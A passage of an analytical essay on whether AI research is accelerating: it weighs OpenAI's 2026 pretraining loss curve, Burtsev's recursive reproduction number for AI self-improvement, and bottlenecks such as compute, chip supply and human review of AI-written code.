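The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the main early stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Pachocki argues that this measure is key to understanding progress in AI, because the other training methods mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

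According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

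*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. Standard scaling laws instead predict a gradual slowdown. For example, if a model's avoidable loss starts at 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of what remains, the first three increases remove 0.050, 0.045 and 0.041.

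However, the sevenfold figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Before that, loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within about a year, which is half the new annual rate. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, which is twice the rate of the slow period and less than a third of the new rate.

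gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this explains most of the jump. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. In early 2026 it solved the problem, put two years of research into one model, and then trained larger ones with computing power it had not been able to use before. In this account, the work is ordinary human research, and the fast rate should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. An LessWrong user's reconstruction from public remarks is not proof, but any claim that AI caused the jump has to beat it.

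Better data could also explain part of the fall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small and provide little evidence about OpenAI's private data. Better data and AI labour are also largely compatible explanations, since AI can write, sort and clean the data.

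The measure may distort the curve. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code of that kind would do better without being generally more capable. GPT-4o also introduced a new way of dividing text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token. If the new method divides the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. An uncorrected change would have hidden progress in 2024 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was, but it would not explain why loss fell in 2026. Mowshowitz says Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

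### What loss leaves out

Pachocki wanted laboratories to agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan also thinks that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could find better training methods while they waited at the limit.

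Loss can miss differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with most of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two broad capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which loss does not capture.

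The sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it does not show that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from AI systems doing research. Pachocki wrote that a similar burst of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If it does, and there is no backlog left to explain it, the case that AI caused it will be much stronger.

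### The recursive reproduction number

Speed alone can't settle whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a different test, modelled on the reproduction number of a disease. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next system, and if R is below 1, the effect fades.

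Suppose a new model could make research 10% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people can't check its work quickly enough. Suppose also that its discoveries use up some easy ideas and make further research 4% less productive. R is then 0.5 × 10/4 = 1.25. If each effect has time to play out in full, an extra improvement of 1 unit leads to 1.25 units in the next round, then 1.56, then 1.95. If research instead gets 8% less productive, R is 0.625 and the improvements shrink to 0.63, 0.39 and 0.24 units. The company could then bring R up to 1 by raising the share of the benefit that isn't lost from 50% to 80%, without making the model more intelligent.

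This R is different from the returns exponent, but without delays R is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, because both conditions require added research ability to outweigh rising difficulty.

A loop can cross this threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose R is 1.25 and gains take half a year to reach the next system. At the slow pace of research at the start of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a small lead takes about 35 years to double. However fast research becomes, the lead can't grow by more than a factor of 1.25 every half-year, so doubling takes at least a year and a half. A company can also make rapid progress with R below 1 by spending more every year. METR's twofold acceleration and OpenAI's loss curve are therefore compatible with R above or below 1.

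Burtsev simulates a field of research with a ceiling, so σ rises as AI approaches it. The table shows his results for different values of *a*, with the values of R that his formulas imply.

| a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
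| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the other values to show different kinds of outcome, so these are not forecasts. In the third row, R only just passes 1 and soon falls below it again, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than with no feedback. Much of the benefit of recursive improvement can therefore come without an explosion. R ends up below 1 in every row because of the assumed ceiling, but a new kind of AI could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

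Companies also learn from each other. If two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1. That is enough for a self-sustaining loop, but neither company would find it by studying only its own data.

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Davidson describes much the same loop in three links and concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

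### What still slows the loop

The main constraints Genewein and colleagues identify are experiments, chip production and testing, and these already matter to different degrees. Davidson reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months but was not confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks computing power could cap the speedup at several times the present pace. Some training methods may also work only in very large models, in which case more researchers would not help much until companies could afford larger experiments.

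Chips and power stations matter more the faster the software improves. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows continuously at 25% a year. If the world has twice the computing power it needs when human-level AI arrives, the supply takes almost 16 years to reach the level superintelligence needs. In the last row of the table, the software would be ready in less than six months. The 16-year estimate assumes the factor of 100, and it assumes that supply keeps growing at its old rate even though computing power has become far more valuable. AI-assisted chip design could shorten the wait, but the factories would still have to be built.

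Checking AI's work is already a problem. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so it has given some of the reviewing to Claude. In a retrospective test, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that Anthropic's engineers missed and that later caused failures of its website. Checking gets harder as AI surpasses people. A program can time a piece of code however clever its author was, but it is much harder to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher has chosen the right problem. An AI judge may share the researcher's mistakes.

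Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. In their view, the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

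This argument is more convincing for the world at large than for AI laboratories. A hospital may need years to change how it works, because it has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Anthropic's staff went from writing nearly all of the company's code to writing less than a fifth of it in about fifteen months. An AI company has unusually few organisational obstacles to using AI, and it controls most of them itself. Capability could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while its effects elsewhere arrive much more slowly.

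### AI research's answers to the four questions

1. The output does improve the improver, and it reaches more of it than in any earlier case. AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and run many of its experiments, and the resulting models are better at both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's changes to itself seem to have made it better at making further changes.

2. The fixed part depends on the system. AlphaEvolve can't change its scoring program, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its language model. In the laboratories, people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, though their share of the work is shrinking. The supply of chips and electricity is outside the software loop altogether.

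3. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about four hours a round. A new model takes months, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs alone last three or four, and new chip factories take years. AI has shortened the work around a training run more than the run itself.

4. Progress has sped up, by a factor of about two at Anthropic on METR's estimate. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026, but partly because its pretraining had stalled before. Both records cover about a year or less, which is too short to show whether the returns exponent is above 1.
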